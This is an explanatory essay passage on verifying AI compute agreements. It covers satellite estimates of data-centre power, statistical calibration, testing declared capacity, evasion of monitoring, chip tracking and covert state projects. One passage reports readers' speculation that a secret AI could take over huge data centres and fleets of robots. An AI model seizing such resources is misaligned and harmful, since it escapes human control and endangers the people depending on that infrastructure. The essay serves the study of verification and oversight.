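A small amount of ground truth goes further if the aim is to estimate an average or a total. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general method for combining many predictions with a few trusted measurements. For an average, it comes down to one line:

corrected mean = mean prediction over all sites + mean of (truth − prediction) over the confirmed sites

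Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the "difference estimator". It is useful because the predictions can come from any model. A bad model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

Suppose a country has 400 AI data centres, and the images suggest an average of 120 MW each. At 20 confirmed sites, the true figure is 10 MW higher than the prediction on average, and these differences have a standard deviation of 40 MW. The corrected mean is 130 MW, and its 95 per cent margin of error is:

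1.96 × 40 / √20 ≈ 18 MW

The first average covers all 400 sites, so it adds no sampling error. If the 400 were a sample from a larger number of sites, the formula would need a second term for that error. The country's total is 400 times the average, or 52 GW, give or take 7 GW.

The image-based predictions are well worth having. If true power varied between sites with a standard deviation of 80 MW, an inspector who ignored the images and averaged the 20 confirmed sites would have a margin of error of 35 MW. The inspector would need 80 confirmed sites to reduce that margin to 18 MW.

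With very few confirmed sites, however, the correction can make estimates less accurate. With 20 sites, its standard error is 40/√20, or about 9 MW, so it helps on average only if the model's bias is larger than that. With four, the bias would have to exceed 20 MW. Similarly, in the test on aid projects, when 10 per cent of places had new surveys, prediction-powered inference had an average error of 0.73 points, slightly worse than the 0.69 for uncorrected estimates. With more surveys, it did better than Tweedie's correction.

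*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) reduces the risk from poor predictions by adjusting how much weight they get. A weight of one gives the formula above, and a weight of zero gives the plain average of the confirmed sites. The method sets the weight from the data, so useless predictions get little weight.

None of this makes the estimate for a single site much more accurate. In the example, a site predicted at 120 MW gets a corrected estimate of 130 MW, but the true figure could easily be 80 MW higher or lower, because the 40 MW differences average out only over many sites. If n confirmed sites and a new site all come from the same population, the error at the new site has an n/(n + 1) chance of being no larger than the largest error so far. With four confirmed sites, that chance is 80 per cent, and a verifier who wants 95 per cent needs 19.

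### Why the confirmed sites must be a random sample

Prediction-powered inference is guaranteed to produce 95 per cent ranges that contain the true value about 95 per cent of the time. A separate group of statisticians tested this in *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) and found that it held, whereas an earlier method's ranges were this reliable only when the prediction model was close to perfect. But the guarantee depends on two conditions that data centres don't currently meet.

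The confirmed sites used to correct the model's estimates must not have been used to build the model. Epoch AI's reference cases fail this condition because Epoch tuned its cooling model partly on them. An analyst could keep half the confirmed sites for fitting and half for correcting, but in the example this would widen the margin from 18 to 25 MW. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses every site for both purposes. It splits the confirmed sites into groups, fits the model on all but one group, measures the errors on the group left out, and repeats this until each group has been left out once. In its tests, this gave narrower ranges than splitting the data in half.

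The other condition is harder to meet. The confirmed sites must be a random sample of all sites, or at least resemble one. Today's confirmed sites are those whose owners had to file a document or wanted to publish a number. They are mostly American and unusually large. They may also be fuller than average, since a company is more likely to announce a finished, busy building than a half-empty one.

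For example, suppose that 240 of the 400 sites are like the confirmed ones, with a true figure 10 MW above the prediction. At the other 160, in countries that publish nothing, the true figure is 60 MW above. The predictions are then 30 MW too low on average, so the true mean is 150 MW, just outside the range of 112 to 148 MW. Confirming another 60 sites like those already confirmed would narrow the range to between 121 and 139 MW and make the verifier more confident in the wrong answer.

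If the verifier knows which group each site belongs to, it can correct each group separately. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to some cases in which the two sets of data differ in known ways. But the verifier still needs a few confirmed sites in every group. If the sample contains no Chinese sites, no statistical adjustment can produce a correction for them.

### Choosing the next site to confirm

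Until more sites are confirmed, estimates must rely partly on engineering knowledge. Manufacturers' specifications already show how much heat each cooling unit removes, and knowledge of local design rules could show how much spare equipment to expect. If engineers in a country normally install between 10 and 25 per cent more chillers than they need, then 100 chillers of 1 MW each imply a design load of 80 to 91 MW. This range is only as reliable as the engineers' experience, and it may not cover an unusual owner.

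An analyst can also choose carefully which site to confirm next. Some errors are common to every site in a country or every site by one builder, while others are peculiar to one site. Suppose the common error for Chinese sites is a factor of 1.5 and the individual error a factor of 1.3. Combining them as in the calculation for training compute, and allowing for what each confirmed site reveals about the common error, gives the uncertainty for the next Chinese site:

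| Confirmed sites in China | Error factor for the next one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.37 |
| 5 | 1.33 |
| Unlimited | 1.30 |

The first confirmed site removes about two-thirds of the avoidable error, more than the next four combined. If the Chinese estimates share an error specific to China, confirming another site in Texas would not improve them. Public researchers would therefore learn more from one reliable figure for Horinger, or for one of Amazon's buildings without visible fans, than from several more permits for American sites with ordinary chillers.

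The verifier can favor unusual sites without breaking the rule about random samples if it gives them a higher chance of selection, rather than picking them outright, and records each site's chance. If it draws sites with unfamiliar designs with a probability of one in two and familiar ones with a probability of one in twenty, each unfamiliar site in the sample stands for two sites and each familiar one for twenty. Weighting the sites by these numbers gives an unbiased average. Public researchers can't do this, because they don't decide which companies disclose their figures.

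### Inspections as a source of ground truth

Inspectors working under an international agreement could choose declared sites at random and visit them, whether or not the owners would have chosen to publish anything. Wasil and colleagues want verification to give warnings that are both early and reliable. Satellite images can provide early warnings because they need no one's permission. To know how reliable the images are, a verifier needs sites where someone has looked inside.

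Inspectors could check nearly every step of the estimate in one visit if a satellite photographed the site on the same day. They could read the power meters for the whole facility and for the computing equipment, which would give the PUE. They could also ask which cooling units are spares, note the type of chip and count the racks in use. The analyst could then tell whether an error came from the fans, the overheads or the chips, which isn't possible with only a published figure for total power.

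The number of visits depends on the precision needed. With the same standard deviation of 40 MW, 20 random visits estimate the average to within 18 MW, and 62 estimate it to within 10 MW. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many visits. Some visits would have to be repeated every year or two as builders changed their cooling designs and chips.

Calibration needs much less than a full inspection, which owners might oppose for fear of revealing commercial secrets. A sealed meter reading and a count of spare chillers would settle the power estimate without revealing anything about the models being trained. Even before any treaty exists, a government could require data centres on its own territory to report metered power in confidence. If the United States did this, it would fix the shortage of ground truth for American designs, though not for Chinese ones.

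Random inspections of declared sites would still leave estimates for undeclared sites uncalibrated. Undeclared sites can't be selected for inspection, and their owners may have built them differently to hide them.

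## Checking a declared figure against the images

If an agreement required owners to report the power capacity of their data centres, a verifier would have both a declared figure and an estimate from images for each site. The two would rarely match exactly, even when the owner was honest. Economists have a similar problem with GDP. Official growth figures can be wrong through carelessness or dishonesty, and satellite records of night lights provide a second estimate.

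### Averaging official growth with night lights

In *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012) treat official growth and growth in night lights as two noisy measures of a country's true growth:

official growth = true growth + error

growth in lights = β × true growth + another error

The error in the lights-based estimate comes partly from the sensors and partly from differences between economies, since growth in steel production adds more visible light than growth in software. The model assumes that this error is independent of the error in the official figure, which is plausible because cloud and ageing sensors have nothing to do with mistakes in a statistics office.

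To predict GDP growth from lights, the researchers regressed official growth on growth in lights. The slope, called an elasticity, was about 0.3, so an extra 10 per cent of light predicts about 3 per cent more GDP. They then combined the prediction with the official figure:

combined estimate = w × official growth + (1 − w) × growth predicted from lights

If the errors are independent, the combined estimate has an error variance of w² × V(official) + (1 − w)² × V(lights), where each V is the error variance of one measure. This is smallest when:

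w = V(lights) / (V(lights) + V(official))

The official figure gets more weight when the lights are noisier. For 30 countries with very poor statistics, the researchers' results imply error variances over 13 years of 0.0347 for the lights prediction and 0.037 for official growth, which give the official figure a weight of 0.48. In 83 low- and middle-income countries with better statistics, the error variance of official growth is only 0.006, so its weight rises to 0.85. In the 30 countries, averaging the two figures cuts the typical error from about 1.5 to 1.0 percentage points a year.

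| Average growth per year, 1992–93 to 2005–06 | Official | Predicted from lights | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 10.0% | 3.3% | 6.5% |
| Angola | 7.0% | 3.9% | 5.4% |
| The Gambia | 3.8% | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| Burundi | −0.7% | 2.9% | 1.1% |

The lights column contains less information about each country than it seems to. The regression predicts growth of about 2.8 per cent a year for a country whose lights did not change, so the 2.9 per cent for Burundi means its lights hardly grew. Most of the upward correction comes from data on other countries.

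The weights also depend on an assumption, because the model has four unknown quantities and the data supply only three equations. Henderson and colleagues assumed that 90 per cent of the variation in official growth among the better-measured countries was real. Assuming 100 per cent instead would give the official figure a weight of 0.56 in the 30 poorly measured countries, and assuming 60 per cent would give it a weight of 0.26. A verifier would likewise need some independent idea of how reliable declarations are before deciding how much weight to give them.

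The elasticity of 0.3 does not apply everywhere either. Gibson, Kim and Li (2024), in *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth*, got 0.18 for changes over time in US counties and found that the value depends on the sensor and the size of the areas. Other economists have applied the national figure of 0.3 to local studies. One group estimated that India's withdrawal of banknotes in 2016 reduced light in affected districts by 12 per cent, multiplied that by 0.3 and concluded that output had fallen by 3.6 per cent. *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (2026) also finds that a relation fitted at one scale needs recalibrating before use at another.

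### Testing whether autocracies exaggerate

Averaging works for honest mistakes, which are as likely to be too high as too low, but it works badly for lies. Henderson and colleagues suspected that Myanmar's military government might have inflated its figure of 10 per cent. If it did, a weight of 0.48 on that figure leaves nearly half of the exaggeration in the combined estimate.

In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) used lights to test for exaggeration instead. The study covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and measures how autocratic each one was with an index from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties. In simplified form, the test estimates m in this equation:

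reported growth = elasticity × (1 + m × autocracy) × growth in lights

If autocracy is 0 for a democracy and 1 for an autocracy, m is the extra growth that autocracies report for the same increase in light. Martinez's main estimate of m is about 35 per cent. An autocracy that really grew by 2 per cent would report 2.7 per cent, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago.

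Sloppy statistics alone would not produce this result, because random errors in GDP scatter the points more widely around the line but don't make it steeper. Henderson and colleagues found almost the same slope in countries with good statistics as in countries with bad ones.

A more serious objection is that autocracies' economies may grow mainly through industries that produce little light at night, in which case they would report more growth for each unit of light without lying. Martinez replies that the gap remains after accounting for many differences between countries, including economic structure and level of development. It is also larger when governments have more reason to exaggerate and when they face weaker constraints. Martinez told VOA (2022) that in democracies the media and opposition parties question the numbers. Lying explains these variations in the gap more easily than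 differences in industry do, though an unmeasured difference could still account for part of the gap.

Using democracies as the baseline raises another problem. *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting* (2019) finds that they overstate growth too, and that an overstatement of about 1 per cent precedes a rise of about 0.5 per cent in support for the government. If so, the 35 per cent measures how much more autocracies exaggerate than democracies do, and true growth in both groups would be lower than Martinez's correction suggests.

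Even if the 35 per cent is exactly right, it is an average and can't show whether any one country exaggerated. Some autocracies may exaggerate by far more and others not at all. Applying the average to China, for example, could be misleading. China reported growth of 6.8 per cent in late 2015, and in *Is Chinese Growth Overstated?* (2017), the New York Fed economists Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin concluded that true growth was very unlikely to have been much below 6 per cent. Dividing the reported figure by 1.35 would give 5 per cent, which is close to what some sceptics on Wall Street believed at the time.

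The researchers used night lights across Chinese provinces to decide how much weight to give three other indicators: electricity production, rail freight and bank lending. Lending deserved six to eight times as much weight as freight, whose steep fall had caused much of the alarm. However, they scaled their index to match official growth before 2012, so if China had been exaggerating by the same proportion all along, the index would include that exaggeration. Their result is therefore good evidence against a hidden collapse in 2015, but weak evidence that the official level was right.

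### How large a violation the images can show

A data centre's owner can read the site's power meters, so an honest declaration should be accurate to within a few per cent. Suppose the typical error is 5 per cent for the declaration and about 26 per cent for the image estimate. The weighting formula then gives the declaration a weight of 0.96. If the owner declares 100 MW and the images suggest 150 MW, the combined estimate is only about 102 MW. That estimate is reasonable only if the owner is honest, so a verifier should test the declaration against the image estimate rather than average the two.

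The 26 per cent comes from Epoch AI's claim that 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 80 per cent of them lie within 1.28 standard deviations of zero:

standard deviation = ln 1.4 / 1.28 ≈ 0.263

The gap between a declaration of 100 MW and a higher estimate is then:

estimate of 150 MW: ln(150/100) / 0.263 ≈ 1.5 standard deviations

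estimate of 200 MW: ln(200/100) / 0.263 ≈ 2.6 standard deviations

If a site's owner truthfully declared 100 MW, there would be about a 6 per cent chance that the estimate was at least 150 MW, and a 0.4 per cent chance that it was at least 200 MW. A verifier who checked many sites would probably see some of these errors. If the owners of all 96 sites in Epoch AI's database declared their capacity truthfully, about six sites would still get estimates at least 50 per cent above the declared figure, and there would be about a one in three chance that at least one site got an estimate at least twice its declared figure.

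The verifier has to choose how large a gap to act on. A low threshold flags more honest owners, while a high one misses more violations:

| Share of honest sites flagged | Flag a site declared at 100 MW if the estimate exceeds | True capacity at which 80% of violators are caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 140 MW | 175 MW |
| 5% | 154 MW | 192 MW |
| 1% | 184 MW | 230 MW |
| 0.1% | 225 MW | 281 MW |

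Images can therefore reveal that an owner has built about twice the declared capacity, but would usually not reveal an excess of 20 per cent. Even this may be optimistic, because Epoch AI often bases its estimates on permits and company statements as well as images. If 80 per cent of estimates from images alone were within a factor of 2, a site would need nearly four times its declared capacity to be detected as reliably at the 5 per cent threshold.

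If a company understates its capacity and the analyst bases the estimate on the company's own statements, the estimate may match the declared figure even though both are wrong. The analyst should therefore estimate capacity from the images before seeing the declaration.

Very large gaps are also less conclusive than the bell curve implies. Epoch AI's first estimate for a building at Microsoft's Fairwater site was roughly four times its current one because analysts had misidentified the cooling equipment. On the scale above, that error is about five standard deviations, which should almost never happen. When an estimate is several times the declared figure, the verifier should first check that the analyst identified the equipment correctly.

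The chance that a site is in violation also depends on how common cheating is. Suppose 5 per cent of sites declared at 100 MW really have 200 MW and the rest are honest. An estimate of 150 MW raises the chance of a violation from 5 per cent to only 9 per cent, and even an estimate of 200 MW raises it to only 63 per cent.

A verifier could also look for a pattern across many sites, as Martinez did. Averaging over 40 sites would reduce independent errors to about 4 per cent, so a general understatement of 10 per cent would begin to show. But if builders in one country use cooling units that the model overestimates, all their sites will look too large, and the verifier could mistake this for dishonesty. Martinez's check on incentives suggests a way to tell the two apart. If a treaty capped sites at 250 MW and the gaps between estimated and declared figures were much larger among sites declared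 just below the cap, lying would be a more likely explanation than cooling design.

### The gas turbines in Memphis

Counting equipment can test a declared figure much more sharply than estimating megawatts. xAI began operating its first Memphis data centre in June 2024 and brought in gas turbines to help power it. In January 2025, it applied for an air permit to run 15 of them for the foreseeable future, according to a timeline in *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which published the timeline, is a legal nonprofit that opposed the turbines. That spring, SELC worked with volunteer pilots from Southwings to photograph the site from the air, and the photographs showed 35 turbines.

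De Chant (2025) reported in *xAI gets permits for 15 natural gas generators at Memphis data center* that the 35 turbines could generate up to 421 MW, which is about 12 MW each on average. But an analyst could see that there were more than 15 without knowing their output. An analyst might overlook a turbine or mistake another machine for one, but is very unlikely to count 20 that aren't there. Anyone who doubted SELC's count could repeat it from the photographs.

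A photograph of a turbine doesn't show whether it is running. In mid-April, Memphis mayor Paul Young said only 15 were in use, according to the blog 512 Pixels. SELC also obtained thermal images that month. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation that SELC represents, says they showed nearly all the turbines giving off significant heat. This was strong evidence that more than 15 were running.

Neither kind of image could show whether xAI had broken the law, because that depended on whether the turbines needed a permit. At the time of the flight, the company had no permit for any of them, and 15 was only the number in its application. County officials maintained that no permit was needed, although long-standing US Environmental Protection Agency policy required one, as Floodlight reported in *'A different set of rules'*.

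On 2 July 2025, the Shelby County Health Department announced that it would grant the permit for 15 turbines. In a press release that day, SELC objected that the company was still using turbines the permit did not cover. *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* (Belanger, 2025) reported that images showed 24 on site at the time. Two weeks later, SELC appealed on behalf of the NAACP and a local environmental group, Young, Gifted & Green.

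The July figures, 24 turbines against 15, show how much more precise a count can be than an estimate of power. If an analyst had estimated a site's power at the same ratio, 1.6 times the declared figure, the gap would have been only 1.8 standard deviations, and about one honest site in 27 would show a gap at least that large. A miscount is unlikely to explain an excess of nine turbines.

The dispute then moved to Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI was building a gas plant for its second Memphis data centre. In March 2026, the state issued an air permit for the site, where xAI planned to run 41 turbines. In April, the NAACP sued in federal court, alleging that the company had operated 27 turbines there without a permit. Again, the court would have to decide what the law required as well as how many turbines had run.

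A treaty could make counts more useful by requiring owners to declare their visible equipment as well as their power capacity. An owner might report 84 chillers of a named model, 40 generators and two substations, with a date for each planned addition. If an image then showed 96 chillers, the declaration would be wrong or out of date, however much heat each chiller removed. The Ajman images were similarly useful because the developer had made a claim about steel frames that an analyst could check by looking.

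### Grounds for an inspection

A verifier can act on weaker evidence when asking for an inspection than when accusing an owner of cheating, because a visit can clear an honest owner. Suppose owners declare 100 sites at 100 MW each, but five have 200 MW. With the 5 per cent threshold, the verifier would flag about four of the five violators and about five honest sites. Inspectors could visit all nine and read their meters. If the verifier publicly accused the same nine owners based on the images alone, about half the accusations would be false. A threshold that flagged only one honest site in a thousand would avoid nearly all the false accusations, but would catch fewer than two of the five violators.

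## When the party being watched tries to hide

Poverty maps work partly because families have no reason to manipulate what satellites record, such as the material of their roofs. But people do respond once a measurement affects them. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes a census that added a question about flat-screen televisions. To look less wealthy, people under-reported owning one by 16 per cent in a follow-up survey. In Colombia, local officials learned the eligibility rule for a social programme, and the manipulation that followed was equivalent to 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget.

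A state secretly breaking an AI agreement would have more to lose from an accurate estimate than these households did, and far more money to spend to prevent one.

### What deception does to an estimate

Honest errors partly cancel in an average, but errors caused by deception all go in the same direction and are largest where owners have the most to hide. Suppose ten data centres really average 120 MW, and satellite images give the right figure for nine of them. The owner of the tenth makes a 300 MW site look like a 150 MW one. The estimated average is still fairly good, at 105 MW, but the estimate for the one site that mattered is half the true figure.

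Concealment also makes calibration less reliable, because the relation between cooling equipment and power that an analyst learns from declared sites may not hold for a disguised one, no matter how many declared sites inspectors confirm.

Finding nothing also becomes weaker evidence. In the first section's example, an empty search with a 90 per cent detection rate lowered the chance of a secret site from 20 to about 2 per cent. Now suppose that the search finds only 20 per cent of disguised sites, and that the verifier expects four in five secret sites to be disguised. The overall detection rate is then:

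0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34

An empty search now lowers the chance only to 14 per cent. Searching again with the same kind of image barely helps, because a disguise that worked once will probably work again. If it always worked again, a hundred more empty searches would still leave the chance at about 14 per cent.

### Cleaner air on monitored days

The best evidence that people adjust to a monitoring schedule comes from American air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency sets limits on fine particles in the air and penalises counties that exceed them. Many monitoring stations sample only every sixth day to save money. By the agency's 1993 figures, each station cost about $21,000 a year to run on that schedule and $41,000 to run daily. The agency publishes the sampling dates a year ahead.

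Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used a NASA satellite to track pollution on the other five days. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning and measures how much airborne particles dim the sunlight in squares 10 km across. Zou compared monitored and unmonitored days around these stations from 2001 to 2013. Weather and traffic have no six-day cycle, so any regular difference should come from the monitoring schedule.

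Particle pollution was 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days than on other days. The gap disappeared after a station closed, and there was none around stations that sampled daily. The gap was larger when a county had more at stake. It was over 7 per cent when the county's recent pollution had been close to the legal limit, and almost zero when its air had recently been good.

A gap of 7 per cent can change whether a county meets the limit for average fine-particle pollution, which was 15 micrograms per cubic metre. If a county kept up that gap all year, and pollution at ground level followed the satellite measure, a true average of 15.5 would produce a recorded average of about 14.6, and the county would pass.

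Zou also looked for who might be coordinating the reductions. Local governments issue public warnings asking people to pollute less on high-pollution days, and across 346 cities and metropolitan areas a warning was 10 per cent more likely on a monitored day. This pattern doesn't prove that officials planned the whole gap. Counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which pollute heavily and often run below full capacity, were also more likely to have large gaps, so some factories may have acted on their own.

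Local governments also run many of the monitors. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 monitors for signs that someone had switched them off strategically, and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. An AI agreement that relied on owners' own power meters would face the same risk.

In the air pollution study, satellite data revealed the gaming because nobody was trying to manipulate the satellite readings. If satellite images became the official test, owners would have a reason to game those instead. A verifier can make that harder by observing at unpredictable times.

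### Forest clearing below the detection limit

Satellites became the official test in the Brazilian Amazon in 2004, when the government began using alerts from a system called DETER to send environmental police to new clearings. DETER's early images had 250-metre pixels and generally missed clearings smaller than 25 hectares. Over the following years, total deforestation fell steeply, and small clearings made up a growing share of it.

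That shift could be a sign of evasion, but it would also have happened if the policy had simply reduced large clearings. Suppose landowners cleared 75 square kilometres in large plots and 25 in small ones before the alerts, and 20 and 25 afterwards. The share in small plots rises from 25 to 56 per cent, although nobody has switched to smaller plots. Evidence of evasion would have to show an absolute rise in small clearings, or the same landowners changing how they cleared land. The geographer Peter Richards and colleagues argued in 2017 that using the monitoring system for policing had encouraged landowners to clear forest in ways and places that it missed, though they described part of their evidence as only suggestive.

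A verifier could make the same mistake with data centres. If an agreement capped the size of sites and smaller ones became more common, some owners might be evading the cap while others were obeying it.

### Relying on signs that are expensive to fake

Björkegren and colleagues tried to build a model that stays accurate when people know how it works. They studied digital lending in Kenya, where companies use records of phone use to decide who gets a loan, and borrowers learn which habits raise their borrowing limit.

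The method starts from what a person gains by faking. Take a score that adds β points for each unit of some behaviour, such as calls made. If a point is worth one unit of money and faking m units costs (c/2) × m², the person's gain is:

β × m − (c/2) × m²

This is largest when m = β/c, which raises the score by β × m, or β²/c. With β = 2 and c = 1, faking adds 4 points. Halving the weight β to 1 reduces that to 1 point, while keeping it at 2 and using a behaviour ten times as hard to fake (c = 10) reduces it to 0.4. If c were the same for everyone, the lender could subtract the same amount from every score. Because c differs between people, the model has to put less weight on behaviours that are easy to fake, even if they predict income well when nobody is faking.

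The researchers measured how hard phone habits are to manipulate, using an app that recorded the phone use of 1,557 people. They paid randomly chosen participants to change particular habits and observed how much those habits changed. Outgoing messages were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts were easier than calls. Complicated measures, such as how much the length of calls varied, were harder to manipulate than simple averages.

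They then offered people up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. When participants were told how the model worked, the accuracy of a standard model fell by 23 per cent on average, while that of the corrected model fell by about 8 per cent.

For data centres, the same principle favours physical proxies such as heat, which chips always produce when they run. The number of parked cars is easy to change and deserves little weight. But nobody can pay a government to cheat and measure how hard it finds each proxy to change, so engineers would have to estimate the difficulty. A government might also spend money and effort that would make no sense for someone trying to win $10.

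Keeping the model secret is the usual alternative, and lenders often combine it with frequent retraining. In the researchers' simulations, retraining on the latest behaviour could work poorly because people adapted again each time. Retraining would be even harder for a verifier, which might not learn for years, if ever, that an owner had beaten its model.

### How large a hidden site could be

Satellites can find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that with active concealment, sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out with full confidence. Such sites would draw roughly 10 to 100 MW if they used H100s. A site at the top of this range could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP, the highest limit in current treaty proposals, in under six months.

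Koopmanschap and Barten consider a site of 100,000 difficult to conceal, but this is a cautious judgement that no experiment has tested. They describe concealment as under-investigated and note that intelligence agencies may have abilities that don't appear in public research. A government could learn more by having one team disguise a site on its own territory while another team searched for it. This would at least give a detection rate for disguised sites, although a foreign government might hide its sites better or worse than the test team did.

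Koopmanschap and Barten's upper bound on the largest hidden cluster is the roughly one million chips that they expect to remain without a known owner. This bound holds only if inspectors have counted the chips that the known owners say they have, because a company could own chips openly and still use some of them in a place it had not declared.

A single hidden site would probably hold far fewer than a million chips. A million H100s would need about 1.2 GW, as much as the largest campuses now being built, along with enough cooling and power equipment to support that load. The number of missing chips is a better indication of the total a country could have hidden across many sites than of the size of any one site.

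### Following chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to looking for secret data centres, partly because they expect the cheaters to be well-resourced states, which could split the work among many small sites. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also treats computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, and lists control over the movement of AI hardware as one way of doing so.

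The simplest version needs no new technology. Inspectors visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Another version would let chips report their own location. A server at a known place sends a chip a question, the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so:

distance to the chip ≤ speed of light × reply time / 2

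A reply within 2 milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 km away. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. The method works only if the key stays inside the chip, and Scher and Thiergart think most existing chips would need better protection against tampering.

Tracking would also make the search for buildings easier. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, a verifier has to search only for chips that already existed when the agreement began. They expect that as limits on computing fall, this search will fail before the other parts of an agreement do.

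Smuggling shows how far current tracking is from this ideal. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts almost 300,000 H100-equivalents alleged to have been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025. To estimate a total from known cases, it had to assume what share of smuggling comes to light. It used a median of 25 per cent and a range of 10 to 80 per cent, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 200,000 of the chips in known cases reached China, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 2 million at a rate of 10 per cent.

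One recent case suggests that a data centre can be easier to find than the route its chips took. Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* (2026) reports that the US government believes the Chinese company DeepSeek has a data centre in Inner Mongolia full of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips, but isn't sure how DeepSeek got them. The claim comes from an unnamed official, and the building may never have been secret, but the case is still a reason to watch both chips and buildings.

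Export controls are a hard test of chip tracking because the country receiving the chips doesn't support them. In China, for example, selling smuggled chips isn't illegal. If China joined an agreement, its police and customs officers could help enforce it, though a verifier would also have to consider that the government itself might be diverting chips.

### A covert project in Plan A

The most detailed public estimate of what a state could hide comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and each moves its chips to data centres that the other can audit.

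The group estimated with 80 per cent confidence that, if China began preparing a year before the deal, it could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. One branch of the scenario assumes about 500,000, out of 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the group's corresponding estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

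That target is demanding by today's standards. A million chips without a known owner would be about 5 per cent of the current total, and Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling is about 3 per cent. The group assumes that two cooperating governments with access to manufacturers' records would do much better than outside researchers, which is plausible but untested.

Even 500,000 H100-equivalents could be hard to see by 2029. They would need only about 100 MW at the efficiency Epoch AI forecasts for the last building at Google's Omaha site. A project using older, diverted chips would need several times as much power.

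The group does not expect a project of this size to win quickly. In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one of its modellers says that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing capacity that the leading AI companies had before the deal. The modeller estimates about a 10 per cent chance that the project would secretly match top human experts across the board before 2040, and about a 50 per cent chance that the deal would collapse or badly weaken by then.

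Readers have criticised this estimate from both sides. Some think it understates the danger, because someone might discover a learning algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware. A project with 1 per cent of the world's chips, or far less, could then be enough. The modeller replies that people have long been thinking about brain-like designs without success, which suggests that such a leap is hard. Plan A is also meant to slow algorithm research, and another reader estimates that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing.

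Others think a covert project would be less likely or less useful than the group assumes. One reader puts the chance that spies would discover it at over 70 per cent, in a world where the great powers had dismantled the chip industry and were ready to bomb violators. The same reader points out that chips wear out, probably within about five years of heavy use. If half of them failed every five years and the project couldn't replace them, 500,000 chips would shrink to 125,000 in a decade.

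The main disagreement is about how the rest of the world's computing affects the danger from hidden chips. In Plan A, legal computing keeps growing, so a secret cluster of 100,000 chips gives little advantage. If the world had stopped making chips, the same cluster might be the most powerful anywhere. But the reader who favours dismantling the industry argues that a secret AI could do more harm in Plan A, because it could take over huge data centres and fleets of robots. None of these percentages comes from data on covert AI projects, and members of the group had different intuitions about such projects while writing the scenario.

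### What the nuclear record suggests

Governments have used satellites to look for secret nuclear programmes for more than half a century, with mixed results:

| Case | What images showed | What people learned by other means |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1977 | Preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert | Little more was needed, and foreign pressure stopped the test |
| Iraq, 1991 | Many industrial sites, only two of which were on the US list of nuclear targets when the war began | Inspectors found more than 20 sites linked to the weapons programme |
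| North Korea, 1998–99 | Digging at Kumchang-ri that looked like work on an underground nuclear plant | American visitors found empty tunnels |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | New and rebuilt structures at suspected sites | Inspectors found no sign of renewed nuclear work in them |
| North Korea, 2010 | Years of activity at Yongbyon, its best-known nuclear site | A visiting American scientist saw a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges for enriching uranium |

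Images were good at finding large, distinctive outdoor works but much worse at showing what went on inside buildings, even at places that analysts had watched for years. Inspections corrected mistakes in both directions. In 1991 they revealed a programme much larger than expected, and in 1999 and 2003 they cleared suspected sites. The inspectors' findings did not prevent the 2003 invasion of Iraq, so a better estimate is useful only if governments are willing to act on it.

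This record can't provide a detection rate, because it includes only programmes that someone eventually discovered. It may also make AI verification look more promising than it is. After 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency gained wider powers to visit undeclared sites and collect samples. Handling uranium leaves microscopic particles that inspectors can find long afterwards, but AI chips leave no such trace in a room after they are removed. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares each of the agency's tools with a possible AI equivalent.

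### Why several signs are harder to suppress than one

An owner who wants to hide a data centre has to hide every sign that could reveal it, and each one adds to the cost. Suppose a verifier has four methods, such as satellite images, electricity records, chip tracking and informants, and each has only a 30 per cent chance of revealing a disguised site. If the methods fail independently, the chance that all four miss it is 0.7^4, or about 24 per cent, so the chance that at least one reveals it is about 76 per cent.

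False alarms add up as well. If each method wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent sites, 19 per cent of them will get at least one flag. If the verifier instead waits until two methods agree, it catches 35 per cent of disguised sites and flags only 1.4 per cent of innocent ones. Both rates are better than those of any single method.

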